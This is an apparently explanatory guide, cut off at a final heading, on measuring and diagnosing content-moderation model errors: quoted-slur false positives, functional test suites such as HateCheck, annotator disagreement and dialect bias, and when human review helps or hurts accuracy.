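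The causes they name don't include wrong gold labels, but a review of another part of the system found signs of such labels. Pinterest trains the model partly on explanations that another model writes to justify human labels. The review flagged 7.8 percent of a sample of these explanations as unfaithful to the evidence, and 44 percent of those appeared to result from errors in the human annotation.

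*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 test of five commercial moderation services: OpenAI's, Google's, Microsoft's, Amazon's and Perspective. Two of the researchers assigned causes by hand to 928 wrong flags and 1,086 misses, using a list based on earlier research. They coded the first tenth of the cases together, refined their definitions on the second tenth and measured their agreement on the third. Kappa was 0.61 for wrong flags and 0.59 for misses, excluding cases that either researcher had marked "unsure". They then divided the remaining cases between them.

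The reviewers' list of codes included one for disagreeing with the gold label. Depending on the service, they used it for 2 to 13 percent of the wrong flags and 7 to 12 percent of the misses. They marked another 9 to 18 percent of errors "unsure" because they couldn't tell whether the text was hateful or why the model had got it wrong. Altogether, between a tenth and three-tenths of each service's apparent errors were disputed or unexplained. A team that doesn't check the labels may spend time trying to fix model decisions that were correct.

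The coders already knew that each text was an error according to its gold label, and they saw an analysis of which words had pushed the score up or down. They also coded only errors. Slurs accounted for 23 percent of Perspective's wrong flags, but we can't calculate from this how often Perspective flags a permitted slur, because nobody counted the permitted slurs that it didn't flag.

### Quoted slurs, from first error to measured rate

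The platform learns of the first error from the newspaper's appeal. The model scored the post 0.91, and the platform removes anything above 0.9, so a reviewer might blame the threshold.

Over the next month, the appeals team restores 60 posts that the model had removed for hate speech, and 12 of them are news reports that quote a slur. This doesn't yet establish a category failure, because the team doesn't know how many such reports the model handled correctly. If 16 news reports quoted a slur that month, the model wrongly removed at least three-quarters of them. If 1,200 did, the 12 known errors are 1 percent, which is no higher than the model's error rate on permitted posts in general. Newspapers may also appeal more often than other users, which would raise their share of the restored posts even if the model handled quotations no worse than other content.

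The 12 restored posts are a count of errors, without the total needed to calculate an error rate. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) warns that people who study only errors can mistake a feature for the cause of failure when it is just as common in correct decisions. *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025), a paper on generating software workflows, describes a simple table that avoids this mistake. The researchers read some of the model's output to find features that seemed to cause trouble, then marked every test item 1 or 0 for each feature, however well the model had done on it. Comparing these marks with the scores made it easy to see which features might be contributing to poor results.

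The moderation team writes down its hypothesis that the model removes a large share of the news reports that quote a slur, because it reacts to slurs even when they are quoted. The team could be wrong about the rate, which might be close to 1 percent, or about the cause, since the model might be reacting to descriptions of violent crime, which are also common in court reports.

The team searches the text of the following month's posts and finds 6,000 that contain a listed slur inside quotation marks. They draw 200 of these at random, including posts that the model did not act on. Two reviewers judge each post separately, without seeing the model's decision, and then discuss any disagreements.

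| Reviewers' judgment | Posts | Model flags | Model leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted news report | 130 | 78 | 52 |
| Violation | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Unresolved | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 139 | 61 |

Most of the violations put a slur in quotation marks but still aim it at someone. The model wrongly flags 78 of the 130 permitted reports, a false-positive rate of 60 percent (95 percent Wilson interval, 51 to 68 percent). The rate for permitted posts in general is about 1 percent. The reviewers couldn't settle ten posts under the rule as written, but the rate stays between 59 and 62 percent however the policy team decides them.

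The 78 wrong flags are 39 percent of the sample. At that rate, about 2,340 of the 6,000 posts that month would have been wrongly removed, with a range of roughly 1,950 to 2,750. The previous month had only 12 successful appeals, too few to suggest a problem this size.

Next, the reviewers assign a cause to each wrongly flagged report. Nine scored between 0.90 and 0.92, as the newspaper's original post did, so a slightly higher threshold would have prevented these errors. In five, the software cut off the article before the sentence that identified the speaker. The other 64 scored above 0.92 although the model received the whole text, so the reviewers classify them as misreadings. The threshold, which was the apparent cause of the original error, therefore explains only nine of the 78 cases.

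The team then makes two edited copies of each of the 78 reports. The first copy replaces the slur with the words "a racial slur" and keeps the description of the crime. The model no longer flags 71 of these copies, so the slur, not the crime, caused most of the flags. The second copy keeps the slur but no longer quotes it or names the speaker, so the writer appears to be insulting the victim. This copy breaks the policy, yet the median score rises only from 0.96 to 0.97, so presenting the slur as a quotation had almost no effect on the model's score.

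Reviewers also have to judge the edited copies, because an edit can change more than the team intended. Some of Yue and Vance's pronoun swaps may have done this.

The model has a high error rate in one category, and most of the errors share a cause, which makes this a category failure. The rate applies only to posts that the search can find. A screenshot of the same newspaper page contains no searchable text, so the team would need a separate sample to find out how the model treats screenshots.

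### A rule that fired on 78 percent of posts

Many moderation systems use simple rules to decide which posts reach a model, and a fault in such a rule can be hard to spot in the final decisions. Yu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?*, found several such faults in their own system, which measured exaggerated and alarmist language in 13,060 posts from influencers and news organizations on six platforms. A list of text patterns picked out candidate posts, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, made the final judgment. In the finished version, 86 percent of posts trigger no pattern or filter, so they never reach the model.

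One pattern in the first version was supposed to detect shouting by matching words in capital letters. A programming mistake made it ignore case, so it matched any word of four or more letters and fired on 78 percent of posts. Another pattern, meant for "EVERYTHING", also matched "everything". Other faults kept posts from reaching the model. For example, a post whose only suspicious word was "unprecedented" was never sent to the model because the system required two weak signals.

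The 78 percent figure is a share of all posts, not just errors. It is strong evidence of a failure even without gold labels, because nobody would expect three-quarters of posts to contain shouting.

The auditor that exposed these faults was a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which labeled posts without seeing the system's output. After the repairs, two members of the research team labeled 198 new posts, also without seeing the output. Measured against their labels, the system's F1 rose from 0.24 to 0.52 on the five platforms where the original and repaired versions had classified the same text. The improvement reflects all the repairs, not just the one to the capitals rule.

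Claude's labels matched the two people's only moderately, with an F1 of 0.60 to 0.61. Yu and colleagues conclude that audits by language models are useful for finding defects but overstate accuracy, so they use human labels to report how well the system works. This is sensible because a programmer can read the code to confirm a defect in a pattern that an audit flags as possibly broken, even if many of the auditor's labels were wrong. An accuracy figure depends on all the labels and has no such independent check.

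The human labels also revealed misses that remained after the repairs. Personal-finance video titles such as "Your money is about to be worth a lot less" contain none of the listed patterns, so the system still passed them without running the model.

### Tests written by people

A team that has a hypothesis but too few real posts to test it can write its own test posts. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), the best-known collection of such posts for hate speech, borrows the idea of functional testing from software engineering. Each functional test contains short texts of one kind that all have the same correct answer. A model might recognize hate that contains swear words but also flag harmless swearing, so *HateCheck* tests the two separately.

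Röttger and colleagues decided what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organizations that deal with online hate. One interviewee said that some people quote someone to call that person out, "but that will get picked up by the system". The researchers chose 29 tests from 59 candidates. They left out hateful humor, because people disagree about it, and anything that depends on earlier messages.

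Eighteen tests contain hate, and 11 contain harmless text that resembles it. Each harmless text is a minimal edit of a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". A program generated most of the texts by inserting the names of seven groups into templates. Five trained annotators judged every text. The researchers discarded those on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with others from the same templates, leaving 3,728 texts.

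They tested two models based on BERT, an early language model, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives the share of texts each model got right in four of the tests.

| Test | First BERT model | Second BERT model | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | 89% | 91% | 99% | 8% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | 60% | 41% | 66% | 50% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | 40% | 33% | 28% | 19% |
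| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | 27% | 33% | 16% | 80% |

Perspective caught almost all the open hatred but also flagged 84 percent of the texts that quoted hate to condemn it. SiftNinja did much better on quotations, but mainly because it flagged so little. A program that never flags anything would get 100 percent on the quotations, so that score means little without the result for open hatred.

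Philosophers would say that Perspective confused use with mention. Someone who writes a slur to insult a person uses it, while someone who reports the insult only mentions it. According to *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), models that don't make this distinction censor people who object to hate, and teaching them the distinction helps. *HateCheck* tests only one kind of mention, quotation by people who condemn what they quote. A neutral court report quotes without condemning, so a platform worried about news coverage would have to write additional test cases.

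*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. It keeps the tests on quoted hate but drops those on reclaimed slurs and on harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents for these. The collection contains 36,582 texts, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), which tested ChatGPT on it. A platform that wants to test reclaimed slurs in Arabic, for example, still has to find native speakers to write the texts.

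### Commercial services and synthetic sentences

*HateCheck* exposed these weaknesses in 2020, and *Lost in Moderation* shows that commercial services still had similar ones in 2024. Hartmann and colleagues tested the five services on four existing datasets, in a study that took more than five million queries. On Civil Comments, where most of the abuse is explicit, Perspective missed 21 percent of the hateful texts and Amazon's service missed 8 percent. On ToxiGen, a largely machine-written collection in which hate is implied without slurs or swearing, Perspective missed 75 percent and Amazon's service missed 52 percent.

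Hartmann and colleagues also used matched edits. They took sentences that mention a marginalized group, swapped in the name of a dominant group and compared the scores. This requires no gold label, because changing the group in a neutral sentence shouldn't affect the score. On the services' scale from 0 to 1, "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24 and "LGBTQ+" by 0.05. Not every group fared worse than its counterpart, since words for Latino people got slightly lower scores than "white" in most of the tests.

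Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, applied the idea on a much larger scale. They generated more than 1.3 million hateful, positive and neutral sentences. Each begins with "all" or "some", followed by one of 125 groups and a stock phrase, and many of the hateful ones end with a call to exclude or harm the group. In this factorial design, every group appears with the same phrases, so a difference in scores between two groups can't come from the phrases. They ran the sentences through Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose language models that newer versions have since replaced.

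The systems often disagreed about identical text. Hateful sentences about Christians scored an average of 0.97 on Mistral's moderation service and 0.59 on Perspective. Such gaps make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is, because the systems flag text at different scores. OpenAI's service appeared to flag anything above about 0.40, and Mistral's anything above about 0.63.

The positive sentences are more relevant to slurs. Some follow the pattern "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was one for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores of 0.86 to nearly 1, and OpenAI's moderation service gave 0.02 to 0.14. Which of them is wrong depends on the policy. The sentence might pass under a rule against attacking people but violates a rule against the word itself. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* notes that people disagree about whether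 some slurs are acceptable even as mentions, particularly when a writer could easily avoid the word. A reviewer who finds such a gap between the two systems' scores should first check the written policy, because there may be no model error to explain.

### Why written tests can't give error rates

A model that fails a well-made test has a weakness, and the matched texts help narrow down the reason. Perspective flagged 84 percent of the *HateCheck* texts that quote hate to condemn it, which shows that quotation could mislead the model. The rate for real posts could be different. The texts in *HateCheck* average fewer than nine words, while a newspaper article has many other words that can affect the score. The researchers also chose texts with a clear correct answer, which many real posts lack.

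The number of texts can also make a result look more precise than it is. Each *HateCheck* template produces nearly eight texts on average, which differ only in the group or slur inserted. If a model misreads one, it will probably misread the others, so the 173 quotations provide much less evidence than 173 separate posts would.

The results also depend on the mix of texts chosen for the test. Perspective's miss rate was 21 percent on one dataset and 75 percent on another. Both figures are correct, but neither is its miss rate on a particular platform, which depends on how much of the hate there is explicit and how much is implied. Hartmann and colleagues also balanced their datasets so that half the texts were hateful, which makes precision far higher than it would be on a platform where hate is rare.

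Passing a test is even weaker evidence than failing one because, as Fasching and Lelkes acknowledge, templates can't reproduce coded language, subtle cultural references or new slang. A model could pass every test described here and still miss four out of five posts with coded incitement. Written tests are good for confirming a suspected cause and for checking whether a known weakness has returned after an update.

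### Grouping errors automatically

Sorting hundreds of errors by hand is slow, and reviewers may see only the patterns they expect. Slice discovery algorithms automatically look for groups of similar items on which the model often fails, but a person still has to describe what the items in each group have in common.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether those descriptions are correct. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs, then showed groups of photographs to 15 people and asked them to describe where the model performed badly. Forty of the groups came from two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot. For comparison, participants also saw random selections of photographs the model had got wrong.

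To check the resulting 180 hypotheses, the researchers found up to 40 photographs that matched each description and calculated

gap = accuracy on all photographs of the object − accuracy on those that match the description

To test a hypothesis such as "the model misses stop signs in snow," researchers compared the model's accuracy on snowy stop signs with its accuracy on stop signs in general. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the gap was larger than a set minimum, such as 20 percentage points. In the quoted-slur example, accuracy is 99 percent on permitted posts in general and 40 percent on permitted reports that quote a slur, so the gap is 59 points.

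People were more likely to form a correct hypothesis from an algorithm's groups than from random errors. But they also formed incorrect ones, and the fact that a group looked coherent did not indicate a real failure. Johnson and colleagues counted how many of the 20 photographs shown from each group matched the participant's description, and found no significant link between this number and whether the hypothesis was correct. Earlier researchers had often taken such coherence as evidence that their algorithm worked.

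A group of errors can be misleading because it may omit similar cases that the model got right. Every stop sign in a group may be covered in snow, for example, but the algorithm may have left out many other snowy stop signs that the model detected easily. People also often described the same group differently. Given a group of wrongly removed court reports, one reviewer might write "quoted slurs", another "violent crime" and a third "long articles", and they would have to test the model on new cases to find out who was right. The study was small and used photographs, so we can't infer from it how often the algorithms would help with moderation errors.

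Newer methods use a language model to write the descriptions. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), a language model examines each wrong answer from another model, identifies the first major mistake and gives it a short label. It then merges similar labels into broader categories and assigns each error to one of them, so people don't have to guess what a group has in common. But the procedure examines only wrong answers, so its categories are hypotheses, just as the appeals team's 12 news reports were.

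In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) read conversations between users and ChatGPT, including a shared set of 100, and identified eight types of failure that users don't visibly react to, such as a wrong answer delivered with complete confidence. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 apply these categories to 100,000 conversations, including successful ones, so they could calculate how often failures occurred. The model found some kind of failure in 63 percent of the conversations, and in 79 percent of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong.

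The labels are less certain. Potts and Sudhof measured agreement between two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rather than between a model and people. When both models read the conversations, their agreement on the types of failure, measured by kappa, was 0.52. It rose to 0.81 when they read only a short report listing signals that language models had tagged in each conversation. Two labelers who read the same report will tend to agree, even if it leaves out what went wrong. A platform that sorted its moderation errors this way would need people to read a random sample of the original posts and check the labels against them.

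## Errors and disagreement among human reviewers

The false-positive rate for quoted slurs depended on two reviewers' judgments of 200 posts. If both had misread the same news reports as attacks, the rate would have been wrong, and a larger sample would not have corrected it.

Reviewers make slips, and they also differ from one another in stable ways. A slip is a judgment the reviewer would change on a second look, such as one caused by a wrong click or by reading a post too fast at the end of a shift. A stable difference persists when the reviewer sees the post again, because it comes from what they know, what they value or how they understand the rule.

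### A vote of five

Suppose five annotators label four posts, three with a coded threat and one with an open threat. Only annotators D and E know the community that uses the coded phrase.

| Post | A | B | C | D | E | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded threat 1 | permitted | permitted | permitted | violating | violating | permitted |
| Coded threat 2 | permitted | permitted | permitted | violating | violating | permitted |
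| Coded threat 3 | permitted | permitted | permitted | violating | violating | permitted |
| Open threat | violating | violating | permitted | violating | violating | violating |

Reviewer C clicked the wrong button on the open threat, and the majority vote corrected the mistake. But majority voting also overruled D and E, who had flagged all three coded threats. If the platform keeps only the majority label, a model that allows all three will be scored as correct on each.

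Extra annotators help correct occasional slips. If each of five people independently slips on 10 percent of posts, the majority is wrong on only 0.9 percent. But if only 40 percent of the people in a large annotator pool recognize the coded phrase, and the platform draws five of them at random for each post, the majority labels a coded threat as violating 32 percent of the time. With 25 annotators per post, that falls to 15 percent, so collecting five times as many labels makes the gold labels less accurate for these threats.

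This assumes that D and E are right. A minority can also be consistently mistaken, and the vote count looks the same either way.

### Dialect and missing knowledge

The best-known study of a bias shared by annotators concerns African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets labeled by crowd workers, using software to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in the dialect. In one collection of about 25,000 tweets, this estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". They then trained a classifier on those labels and tested it on tweets that were not in the training data.

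| Tweets | Accuracy | Non-offensive tweets flagged as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |

The classifier had higher accuracy on the dialect where it raised five times as many false alarms. Annotators had labeled most of the dialect tweets offensive and at most about an eighth non-offensive, so errors on the non-offensive tweets barely affected accuracy. The 46 percent false-alarm rate was calculated by treating the annotators' labels as correct. If they had also labeled harmless dialect tweets as offensive, the true rate would probably be higher.

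Sap and colleagues then tested whether annotators would judge the tweets differently if they knew about the dialect. They had crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet and different workers for each set of instructions. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw which dialect the software had inferred, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. The first group called dialect tweets offensive to anyone in 42.5 percent of ratings, the second in 33.1 percent and the third in 30.1 percent. When workers said whether they themselves were offended, only the instruction about race made a statistically significant difference.

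So the original labels partly measured whether annotators had thought about dialect. But the lower figures aren't necessarily right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. A stronger test would compare the new labels with labels from people who speak the dialect.

The classifiers from 2019 are obsolete, but a newer model trained or scored on the same labels would have the same problem. Outsiders can also underrate toxicity. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) reports that African American and LGBTQ raters judged comments in the Civil Comments dataset to be more toxic than raters from neither group did. A pool of outsiders might therefore flag harmless dialect and miss abuse that its targets recognize. Asking all reviewers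 to be stricter or more lenient would fix only one of these errors.

### Scoring a model against people who disagree

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, found a way to estimate how much disagreement comes from slips. They used cases in which the same annotator had, at different times, labeled the same comment twice. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they judged the comment many times without remembering earlier answers. If p is the chance of departing from it on any one occasion, the chance r that two answers differ is

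r = 2p(1 − p), so p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

On Civil Comments they had about 100,000 repeat labels. Among comments that 55 to 60 percent of annotators had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, which makes p about 0.176. The next step removes the expected slips from the vote:

adjusted share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

A 60–40 vote becomes roughly 65–35. (The paper's worked example excludes 18 percent of the labels as noise and splits the rest 54 to 28, nearly the same ratio.) About a third of the annotators would still reject the majority's decision.

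Gordon and colleagues then scored a toxicity model against these estimated individual labels instead of the majority label. For comparison, they scored a hypothetical model that always predicts the majority label.

| Model and labels | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real model, majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Real model, individual labels | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Perfect majority predictor, individual labels | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

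The perfect predictor's recall was 0.494, so about half of all individual "toxic" judgments were about comments that the majority considers acceptable. The adjustment lowered the perfect predictor's performance much less on tasks with less disputed answers. Its accuracy was 99.7 percent on choosing the meaning of an ambiguous word and 91.1 percent on naming the object in a photograph.

The exact numbers are less certain than the general result. A second way of estimating slips gave the perfect predictor an AUC of 0.806. Gordon and colleagues also tested the correction on 577 comments that at least one person had judged three or more times, so those people's usual answers were known. It closed about a quarter of the gap between the ordinary accuracy figure and the one based on usual answers.

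The method also can't distinguish a difference in values from a lack of knowledge. An annotator who always mistakes harmless dialect for abuse is consistent, so the calculation counts that mistake as a stable opinion. Repeat labels would show that C had slipped in the five-person vote, but not whether D and E had understood the phrase.

### Sorting disagreements by cause

The survey *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes a shift from removing disagreement as noise to modeling it as information. It traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators. To find out which of these caused a particular disagreement, someone has to reread the post and ask the annotators what they meant.

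For the test set of *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three fluent speakers label each comment after reading the thread around it. The set has just under 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages. The thread matters because some comments are unclear on their own. In one discussion, a user writes that one situation is a universally accepted crime and "the other is cultural imperialism". It is clear only from the earlier messages that "the other" means Ukrainian refugees joining a Pride march in Poland.

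Even when annotators could see the thread, Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.42 for whether a comment might be toxic. It was much lower for some details of what the comment implied, such as whether it expressed a stereotype (0.03). The annotators then went back over 47 English comments, corrected their own mistakes and assigned a cause to each remaining disagreement. The table gives the results for three of the annotation questions.

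| Outcome | Is the claim positive or negative? | What kind of claim is it? | Does it concern past, present or future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | 55% | 38% | 34% |
| Someone made a mistake | 21% | 11% | 4% |
| Answers differ but all are correct | 2% | 23% | 38% |
| Different, defensible readings | 6% | 15% | 19% |
| No reconciliation possible | 15% | 13% | 4% |

Comments with several causes count under the lowest row that applies. Mistakes were the main cause of disagreement on the first question, while on the third, annotators had mostly picked different but compatible answers. A team that saw only the low kappa values for both questions might have retrained its annotators, which would have done little for the third question.

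Schouten and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent disagreements are harmless or defensible and that the data are of high quality, but their evidence is limited. They sorted only comments that all three annotators agreed had a toxic implication, which leaves out disagreements about whether one was present, the kind that matter most to a platform. The annotators also judged their own answers, and people are inclined to find their own reading defensible.

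### How cues and suggestions sway reviewers

Fatigue can cause more errors in some categories of content than in others. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research indicating that moderators with heavy workloads may concentrate on certain kinds of content and become less sensitive to others. Vague policies and time pressure also make moderators stricter with people who write bluntly or in the vernacular.

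Li and colleagues tested how superficial cues affect judgments about disputes between customers and businesses. They took 100 real disputes from Dianping, a Chinese review platform, and made altered versions of each that differed in one cue, such as whether the business or the customer cited a platform rule or made a threat. Fifty people each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the customer. No participant saw two versions of the same dispute.

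Among the half of participants who worked alone, five cues moved judgments toward the merchant: citing rules, making threats, offering or demanding compensation, using technical language and writing more. Mentioning compensation raised the share who chose "support the merchant" by 15.5 percentage points, and a threat raised it by 11.2 points. Both effects appeared whether the merchant or the customer used the cue. Participants took a merchant's offer of money as sincere, but one participant called a customer's request for a discount unreasonable.

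The other participants also saw a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had written it based on the verdict and reasons of Dianping's volunteer reviewers. The suggestion helped in most conditions. When a dispute contained a threat, support for the customer was 12.1 points higher than in the group without suggestions. But when one side cited a rule, support for the merchant was 8.3 points higher. Links that led nowhere also began to influence people. One participant trusted these unverified links more "given the verification by AI".

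The experiment has several weaknesses. The suggestions were deliberately good, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model gives bad advice. No group saw the same suggestions attributed to people, so we can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of believing it came from AI. The paper also reports the same test statistic for three different comparisons, so its percentages are more reliable than its significance tests. The experiment used disputes over restaurants and hotels, which are quite different from hate speech. Still, participants' judgments changed with what they saw on the screen, which is a serious problem for an audit.

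If reviewers see the model's answer first, their labels can move toward it, which is called anchoring. The invented model catches 10 of 50 posts with coded incitement, so its true recall is 20 percent. Suppose reviewers would recognize all 50 on their own, but accept the model's "no violation" on half of the 40 misses. They record 20 misses, and measured recall rises to 10 out of 30, or 33 percent. If they accept nine-tenths of the model's wrong answers, measured recall is 71 percent. The audit reports a better model because its reviewers did worse. (How often people accept wrong advice when they decide real cases is a separate question.)

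### Sending likely disagreements to a panel

Most platforms can't assign several reviewers to every post. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for volunteer moderators on Reddit that is meant to identify the cases where more opinions would help. A model trained on past decisions predicts how each moderator would vote on a new comment. If it predicts disagreement, the system recommends a panel. Moderators can't see how their colleagues voted until they have voted themselves.

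In an earlier audit of a large Reddit community, two moderators who judged the same comment disagreed 23 percent of the time. A moderator told Koshy and colleagues that such differences can go unnoticed because moderators rarely learn of each other's decisions.

The researchers first simulated the system on about 16,000 comments from a collection with five toxicity ratings per comment. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), which introduced the collection, found some form of disagreement on 85 percent of comments. In the simulation, one randomly chosen rater made the first decision. For comments sent to a panel, a second rater voted, and a third broke any tie. The researchers measured consistency by how often the outcome matched the majority of all five raters.

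Sending just over 30 percent of comments to panels achieved nearly the same consistency as sending all of them, provided the system picked those where the first decision differed from the predicted majority. Picking the comments with the most predicted disagreement barely improved consistency, because a panel helps less when raters split 3–2 than when they split 4–1. If five raters split 4–1, one of them chosen at random sides with the majority 80 percent of the time, and a panel of any three always does. If they split 3–2, a panel raises the figure only from 60 to 70 percent.

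In a more realistic test, 34 crowd workers applied a real rule against rudeness from r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum. The model had far fewer examples to learn from, and only one label for each. About 60 percent of comments then had to go to panels to get a similar benefit, which would be a heavy load for volunteers. The model and people were both 62 percent accurate at predicting which comments would split the raters.

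Consistency in these simulations means agreement with the majority, which is a problem for coded threats. Suppose D reviews one first and removes it. The system predicts that most colleagues would leave it up and sends the case to a panel of three, where D has a 50 percent chance of being outvoted. If A reviews it first and leaves it up, the decision matches the predicted majority and no one else reviews it. The working version of Venire partly avoids this problem because it also recommends a panel whenever it predicts that no side will get 70 percent of the votes. A 3–2 split is below that threshold, but the model can predict the split only if it has learned how D and E vote on such posts.

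Koshy and colleagues had six moderators try the system. Five said the predictions influenced whether they started a panel, and three said the predictions didn't sway their own verdict. People are poor judges of what has swayed them, so an audit panel should hide the predictions as well as the votes.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Independent double review is a simple defense against slips. If two reviewers each slip on 10 percent of posts, both will slip on only 1 percent of posts. Double review works less well when reviewers lack the knowledge to judge a post. Of the ten pairs among the five annotators, six would disagree about a coded threat, which at least alerts the team, but three would agree that it is harmless.

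For posts like these, the platform needs someone who knows the slang or dialect in question, because general training isn't a substitute. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) cites research in which amateurs were more likely than experts to label posts toxic, so expertise does change the labels. But in *ToxiREX*, the experts who labeled English and Dutch agreed less on toxicity (kappas of 0.35 and 0.32) than the students who labeled Turkish (0.60). People with local knowledge also disagree with each other, so one native speaker shouldn't decide for a whole community.

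Recording the votes takes almost no extra work. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) measures disagreement by the distance between the share of "toxic" votes and 0.5. A 3–2 vote has a distance of 0.1 and a unanimous one 0.5, so a team can find the contested labels by sorting on that number. The team can't tell from the share alone whether a dissenting vote was a mistake. If it also stores who cast each vote, it can see that D and E dissent together on the same kind of post and ask them why.

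Clearer rules help when reviewers disagree about what the policy means. A definition alone may not be enough, since Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. Sap and colleagues' instructions were more effective at changing workers' answers, perhaps because they included a fact about the tweet. For quoted slurs, a rule with examples of permitted and prohibited quotations would probably help more than a longer definition of "attack".

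### One rule for everyone

Some disagreements remain after all of this. Two reviewers can fully understand a newspaper's court report and still disagree about whether the newspaper needed to print the slur.

Even when reviewers disagree, a platform has to keep a post up or take it down. Gordon and colleagues make this point themselves, and object to methods that score a model only on how well it predicts the spread of opinion. Fairness is also a good reason to settle such disagreements by policy, because users can't follow a rule whose meaning depends on which reviewer applies it. A moderator of r/ChangeMyView told Koshy and colleagues that people of every political persuasion need to feel they are "getting a fair shake or they don't participate". Another moderator doubted that building consensus was always worth the effort. On the view that policy should settle these disagreements, once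 the policy team has decided that news reports may quote slurs, an annotator who labels such a report as violating has made an error, even if they sincerely object to the policy.

The policy team can settle disagreements about what the platform should allow, such as whether to permit quoted slurs, but not disagreements about facts, such as what a coded phrase means to the people who use it. If most annotators don't understand a phrase used to make threats and the team adopts their reading, it will enforce one rule consistently but leave the threats up.

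The team also has to choose whose judgment counts when a rule needs interpretation. A majority vote favors, by default, the largest group in the annotator pool. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) proposed "jury learning", in which the platform specifies which groups sit on a simulated jury and in what proportions, and a model predicts the jury's decision. In a test described by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), moderators chose juries more diverse than the full set of annotators, and 14 percent of toxicity decisions changed. The platform still gets one decision per post, but someone has to defend the composition of the jury. Research can't settle that choice because, as Xu and Jurgens observe, most fairness evaluations in this field describe how groups differ without defining a fair outcome.

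A platform can enforce one rule and score its model against gold labels that follow the adopted policy, while storing each reviewer's original judgment beside them. When the policy changes, or someone learns what a phrase means, the team can find the affected posts and correct their gold labels without starting the labeling again.

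## Whether human review improves individual decisions

Most reviewers spend their day on live cases, confirming or reversing the model's decisions. A reversal can correct an error or introduce one. When a model is good, most of its decisions are already right, so even fairly careful reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose the model is wrong on a share e of the posts under review. Reviewers correct a share r of its errors and reverse a share w of its correct decisions. They gain r × e and lose w × (1 − e), so

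change in accuracy = re − w(1 − e)

This is positive only if

e > w / (r + w)

If reviewers correct half of the model's errors (r = 50 percent) and wrongly overturn one in fifty of its correct decisions (w = 2 percent), the break-even error rate is 0.02 / 0.52, or about 3.8 percent. Review lowers accuracy when the model's error rate is below that.

The next table applies these two rates to the invented examples from earlier sections. The first three rows come from the 10,000-post test set and the last from the sample of posts with a slur in quotation marks.

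| Posts reviewed | Number | Model errors | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Change in accuracy on these posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 10,000 | 185 (1.85%) | 92.5 | 196.3 | −1.0 points |
| Coded incitement | 50 | 40 (80%) | 20 | 0.2 | +39.6 points |
| Posts with a phrase from the suspicious-phrase list | 400 | 30 (7.5%) | 15 | 7.4 | +1.9 points |
| Flagged posts that quote a slur | 132 | 78 (59%) | 39 | 1.1 | +28.7 points |

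Reviewing every decision lowers overall accuracy from 98.15 to about 97.1 percent. The reviewers fix about 92 errors but make about 196 new ones, because 9,815 of the 10,000 decisions were already correct. The same reviewers, working the same way, raise accuracy on coded incitement by almost 40 percentage points.

No platform can carry out the plan in the second row, though, because it would have to know already that those 50 posts are incitement. It can only route posts by what is visible beforehand, such as wording, score or a user report. The phrase list does that for coded threats, but it also brings in hundreds of harmless posts, so the gain shrinks to 1.9 points, assuming the model is right about the other 370 posts. Quoted slurs are easier to route, since software can find flagged posts with a listed slur inside quotation marks, and more than half of those flags are wrong.

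In their experiments on uncertainty, Kivlichan and colleagues simulated a moderator who never made a mistake. This amounts to setting r to 100 percent and w to 0, so review can never do harm.

### Unequal reviewers and unequal errors

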